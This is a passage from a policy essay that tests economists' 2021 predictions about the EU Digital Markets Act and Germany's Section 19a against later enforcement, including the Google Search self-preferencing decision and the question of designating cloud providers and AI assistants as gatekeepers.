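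The courts have been quicker too. The Federal Court of Justice took 21 months to decide one of the two appeals against findings of paramount significance and 23 months to decide the other. As of April 2026, there was no comparable experience with appeals against conduct orders.

Haucap and Schweitzer were therefore right that tailoring delays when a company has to change. But the Google Search example suggests that a ready-made duty saves little time once a company disputes what the duty means.

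### Finding self-preferencing in a ranking

Haucap and Schweitzer also expected self-preferencing to be hard to detect without a long examination of the algorithm, but in the Google Search case much of the evidence was visible on the results page. The European Commission found that Google placed its own services at the top or gave them better visuals and filters, without giving similar services from other companies the same prominence (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

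The difficult part was deciding what to compare. The decision runs to 153 pages and covers nine Google services, as described by Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*. The Commission asked three questions about each:

- Does Google offer a service that is distinct from ordinary search but appears with its results?
- Do other companies offer similar services that Google also ranks?
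- Does Google treat its own more favourably?

A box that lets people filter and compare flights, for example, is a distinct service because it does more than help them find websites. A solitaire game that Google programs itself and lets people play on the results page is also a distinct service. The sports panel is one too, partly because Google fills it mainly with licensed data instead of searching the whole web.

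This does not refute the 2021 warning, which concerned cases like Amazon's product lists, where no special box reveals the preference. None of the DMA non-compliance proceedings that the Commission listed in April 2026 concerned Amazon. The algorithm may matter again for Google, too. Its new European results page, introduced on 8 September 2026, puts one specialised search engine at the top and two more below it, followed by a row of hotels, airlines and restaurants. Google's algorithm still decides the order, according to Stanciuc's *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (2026).

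The duty itself may also do harm. Google called the new page the biggest drop in quality in the search engine's history, and complained that it favours intermediaries over local businesses. Stanciuc notes that all the figures behind the warning come from Google. But hotels, airlines and shops had also complained about earlier changes. In the Commission's review, trade associations reported that some retailers had lost 40 to 50% of their unpaid search traffic and small hospitality businesses 20 to 30% of their web traffic or direct sales. These figures come from interested parties, and traffic can fall for other reasons.

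The objective justification defence that Haucap and Schweitzer proposed would have let Google argue that its own display served users and hotels better, but it would probably also have made a 28-month case longer. The Commission thinks Google can comply and still offer a good service, and in July it described some of Google's proposed changes as substantial progress. In a joint statement published by the European railway association, CER's *Commission decision against Alphabet under Article 6(5) DMA* (2026), rail, airline and hotel groups welcomed the decision but considered it unresolved how compliance would work in practice.

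### Who checks that companies comply?

Haucap and Schweitzer preferred the draft DMA to Section 19a on compliance and predicted that the GWB would need stronger compliance rules.

The DMA has produced much more routine supervision than Section 19a. Gatekeepers must appoint compliance officers and report every year on their compliance. The Commission also holds public workshops, for which 1,800 people registered in 2025. It received 152 submissions through its whistleblower tool between May 2024 and its April 2026 review. Section 19a has no comparable annual reporting, but the German government judged the provision effective in its review and did not propose adding such a requirement.

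More reporting does not guarantee reliable information. Several respondents to the Commission's review called the companies' reports self-serving, and workshop participants complained about evasive answers. Some wanted independent audits of whether the companies' changes work. The Commission plans to revise its reporting template and improve the public versions of the reports. It sees no need for larger fines. The Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and according to Rijo, the Google Search fine was 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover.

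So the 2021 judgement holds up as a comparison of the two laws' tools. It is less certain that the tools make companies comply, because the Commission dates Google's breach to March 2024, when the duties began to apply.

### Haucap's own comments since 2022

Haucap's view of this record is harder to establish, though he has had plenty of places to give it. Besides the competition podcast and the newspaper column, he has hosted an economics podcast with the economist Lars Feld since 2021, according to DICE.

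On 30 May 2025, five weeks after the Apple and Meta fines, Haucap and Podszun released an episode of *Bei Anruf Wettbewerb* called "Wettbewerbsdämmerung in Brüssel". The title sounds gloomy, but "Dämmerung" can mean dusk or dawn, and Haucap's view of the DMA can't be inferred from it. His remarks at the Berlin conference twelve days later concerned subsidies and merger control. He is not known to have returned to the three recommendations or assessed the fines in any text from 2022 or later.

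## Does he think AI services and cloud computing should be covered?

Haucap has no known public position on whether the DMA should cover AI assistants, AI models or the large cloud providers. Neither his publication list nor the descriptions of his recent podcast episodes include one. His published tests for regulating platforms seem to support special duties more strongly for the largest cloud providers than for AI assistants, but this is an inference, and the tests are inconclusive on several points.

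### What he has published

In the 2021 paper, Haucap and Schweitzer list cloud computing among the draft's core platform services and raise no objection. They do not discuss AI services, though they mention a self-learning algorithm that might rank products on Amazon's marketplace. This is weak evidence of his view on either, because they criticised the duties and the number of companies and did not assess each service on the list. ChatGPT was also not released until November 2022, the month the DMA entered into force, according to the law firm Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence*.

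Three months before that paper, Haucap was one of six economists who assessed the draft at the request of the Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *The EU Digital Markets Act* (Cabral, Haucap and colleagues, 2021), they broadly agreed with the proposal. They noted that its definition of an operating system was loose and might cover Microsoft Office 365, Google Chrome and Facebook, since developers can build extensions for them. They did not ask for a tighter definition because they thought the vagueness gave the regulator "a much-needed degree of flexibility". This is the best clue to how Haucap might treat new software that fits no category neatly, though it is a joint view and concerned add-on services, not chatbots.

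DICE also lists a 2012 article he co-wrote on the benefits of cloud computing and the obstacles to it, and a 2021 chapter on how algorithms might affect welfare. Neither title mentions platform regulation.

Haucap has since discussed AI cases on his podcast with Podszun. In December 2025 they talked about new EU proceedings against Meta over AI in WhatsApp and against Google, also over AI. The episode notes, which appear alongside those for *Benzinpreise außer Kontrolle* (Podszun and Haucap, 2026), list the cases but not his view of them. In March 2026 the two hosts and a cartel investigator from the Bundeskartellamt discussed digital agents that produce collusive prices, which is a question about cartels rather than gatekeepers.

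In February 2026 Haucap and Podszun were sceptical of the Bundeskartellamt's Section 19a decision against Amazon's price controls. They thought the controls had probably increased price competition on the marketplace, and they found it hard to see how they did harm. The authority had not yet published its full reasoning. So Haucap still judges a platform's conduct by its effect on competition, as he did in 2021, and he would probably judge an AI service the same way.

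### Why cloud providers are hard to designate

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. The DMA has always listed cloud computing as a core platform service, but the Commission had not designated any provider as a gatekeeper for it by the time it finished its first review of the law in April 2026, according to *Cloud and AI in focus for DMA* by the law firm Slaughter and May.

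The numerical thresholds are part of the reason. They count end users and business users, which suits a marketplace where the two groups meet. If a railway runs its ticket system on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the railway is an AWS customer, but its passengers have no dealings with AWS and may not know it is involved. Manganelli (2026) argues in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* that the DMA is based on a two-sided platform, while cloud services work more like a vertical pipeline. He thinks this affects the important gateway criterion as well as the user numbers.

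It is also a problem for Haucap and Schweitzer's argument for strict rules, which was that gatekeepers control whether other digital businesses can reach consumers. Amazon's cloud has power over the railway because it would be hard to leave, not because it controls the railway's access to passengers.

*The DMA Meets the Cloud* (2026), from the IE Center for the Governance of Change, describes three market investigations that the Commission opened in November 2025. Two examine whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure qualify for designation on a qualitative assessment rather than numerical thresholds. The third, which could lead to new rules, examines whether the DMA's duties suit cloud markets. In June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that both services should be designated, and by October, according to Stan's report, it was planning to adopt the decisions in November.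 Neither service is on the Commission's public list of designated services.

### Where AI assistants fit

The DMA has no category for AI. Goehsl (2026) argues in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI* that AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, don't fit any of the existing categories.

The category of virtual assistants might still cover some AI services. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests and, in response, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that books a hotel through another company's website arguably gives access to a service, while one that only writes a birthday poem does neither. A product could therefore enter the category as it gains functions, and it would be hard to say when. The economists' panel of 2021 might have seen this as useful flexibility, but it also warned that legal uncertainty can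 discourage innovation.

To close the gap, Goehsl suggests that legislators could either write a general definition of a core platform service or let the Commission add services to the list by delegated act, without a new law each time. The Commission can already extend the DMA's duties this way, but not its list of services. Haucap and Schweitzer wanted to limit the power to add duties. They would have had the same reason to limit a power to add services, since new services bring new companies under the rules.

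AI companies can benefit from the DMA even if no AI service is designated. In January 2026, the Commission opened two sets of specification proceedings on Google's duties for search and Android. The search proceedings dealt partly with whether AI chatbot providers may receive Google's search data. The Android proceedings concerned how competing AI services can use the phone features that are open to Google's own assistant, Gemini. Germany has even less need for an AI category, because Section 19a is not tied to a list of services, but OpenAI is not among the companies it covers.

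### His tests applied to Amazon's cloud

Haucap's publications suggest asking how entrenched a platform is, whether the duties suit its business model, and whether the conduct in question could strengthen competition between platforms. He has not applied these tests to cloud or AI services, so the conclusions below are inferences.

Cabral and colleagues proposed judging how entrenched a platform is by how many of its users also use competing services, and how difficult or expensive this is for them. They noted that shoppers can easily use several online marketplaces, while using a second smartphone operating system means buying another phone. Cloud computing is more like smartphone operating systems, because although a business can rent servers from two providers, moving a large database between them may mean rewriting software and retraining staff.

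The panel added that multi-homing limits a platform's power only if the services are substitutes. A company that stores its data with Amazon and gets its email from Microsoft has two cloud providers, but it cannot easily use one to bargain with the other. Counting such customers would make the market look more competitive than it is. A better measure would be how many customers can run the same task on either cloud, and how much it costs them to switch. If few can, that supports designation.

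However, *Total consumer time*, a 2021 paper Haucap wrote with Gösser, Gürer and five others, proposed a new way to identify gatekeepers, based on consumers' time. Consumers spend hours on social networks and practically no time dealing with Amazon Web Services, so a test of this kind finds companies that control the route to consumers but would probably miss a company that controls the infrastructure behind it.

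The duties also fit cloud computing poorly. A ban on favouring one's own products in a ranking means little to a company that rents out servers, while rules on switching and moving data are much more relevant. Haucap's objection to uniform duties therefore applies especially to cloud computing, and it gives him a good reason to welcome the investigation into whether the duties fit. But he could fairly object that the standard duties could bind Amazon's cloud before the Commission has decided which ones suit it.

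Bundling is harder to judge. If Amazon offered cheap access to its own AI model to every customer who stores data on its servers, independent AI companies that sell through Amazon's cloud would lose business, but Amazon might also become a stronger competitor to Microsoft. The 2021 panel wanted to put bundling on a "grey list" of practices that are banned until the company proves that they help competition, with the same standard of proof as in merger control. Amazon would then have to stop the offer until it met that standard. Whether it could do so depends on evidence about prices and switching, which the tests cannot provide.

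### His tests applied to Google's assistant

Gemini seems less entrenched than Amazon's cloud, since anyone can install two chatbots on the same phone and ask both the same question. The European policy think tank cep found in *Competition in GenAI* that the market for foundation models, the large models on which chatbots run, had become notably more competitive than cep had expected two years earlier. It sees computing power as the main bottleneck. Even Google's search engine faces growing pressure from AI answer services such as Perplexity, according to Goehsl's *What if disruption really happens* (2026).

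However, competition between models does not guarantee competition between assistants. ICLE, an American research centre, argues that AI complicates the assumptions behind the DMA, but accepts that established companies still control cloud infrastructure, data and distribution. Google can preinstall Gemini on new Android phones. If the assistant also reads the owner's calendar and remembers their preferences, switching to another becomes more inconvenient. cep expects companies to compete next over personalised agents like these. The multi-homing test could therefore show no entrenchment among today's chatbots but substantial entrenchment a few years later among agents built into phones.

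Cabral and colleagues also suggested measuring how much businesses depend on traffic from large search engines and social media. The same measure would work for AI assistants. A hotel that gets 2% of its bookings through Gemini can ignore Gemini's terms, but one that gets 40% probably has to accept them.

The case for designating Gemini separately is weak as long as the main problem is access to Android. Google must already open the phone's features to competitors, and the Commission has specified how this applies to AI. A separate designation would make more sense if Gemini itself became the way businesses reach customers.

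Designating OpenAI, by contrast, would add a new company to a group that Haucap and Schweitzer thought might already be too large. In 2021 the panel advised starting with fewer duties and adding more with experience. The DMA's lighter treatment of companies that are not yet entrenched would allow a similar approach, and would suit Haucap's preference for tailored rules better than the full list of duties.

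There is a disagreement within Haucap's own work over the last test, the effect on competition between platforms. Building Gemini into Android is a form of bundling, and the panel would have let Google argue that it strengthens competition with Apple and OpenAI. But the panel put self-preferencing on a "black list", where only extreme considerations could justify an exception. Placing an AI-written answer above the links to other websites could be seen as improving Google's search engine or as favouring its own service. On the panel's approach, Google could use evidence to defend an improvement, but would have almost no defence if the answer were treated as self-preferencing.

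Three months later, Haucap and Schweitzer recommended letting gatekeepers justify individual practices and did not propose a stricter rule for self-preferencing. Haucap has not explained the difference. The panel report had six authors, so he may have accepted a compromise or changed his mind. His publications do not show how strict he would be about AI answers in search.

### What the German AI commission wants

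Podszun, unlike Haucap, has helped write a clear recommendation, as one of three chairs of the German economics ministry's expert commission on competition and AI. The commission published its final report in April 2026. The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz's *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026) recommends classing AI applications as core platform services and designating cloud gatekeepers on qualitative criteria. It also recommends closer control of partnerships between AI companies, of passive shareholdings, and of deals in which a large company hires a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up.

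The commission separates rules that open up markets, such as the DMA, from rules that serve other purposes, such as the EU's data protection law and its AI Act. It wants the government to enforce the first kind firmly and simplify the second. It also wants legislators to develop the DMA's duties further for cloud and AI. This would answer Haucap's objection to applying rules to these services that were designed for other businesses.

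The proposal on AI applications is broader than Haucap's tests clearly support, because it would include services whose users can still switch easily. But adding AI to the DMA's list too early may do little harm, because a company would still have to meet the DMA's three criteria to become a gatekeeper.

Haucap was not a member of this commission, and his podcast with Podszun is no evidence that he agrees with it, since the two sometimes disagree. When they discussed a diversity certificate for law firms in February 2026, Haucap stressed how certificates help consumers, while Podszun warned that competitors might use the scheme to coordinate.

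Some of the commission's members also had a commercial interest in its advice. Podszun's co-chair Rolf Schumann runs Schwarz Digits, and another member, Ferri Abolhassan, runs T-Systems. Both companies sell cloud services and could win customers if it became easier to leave Amazon or Microsoft.
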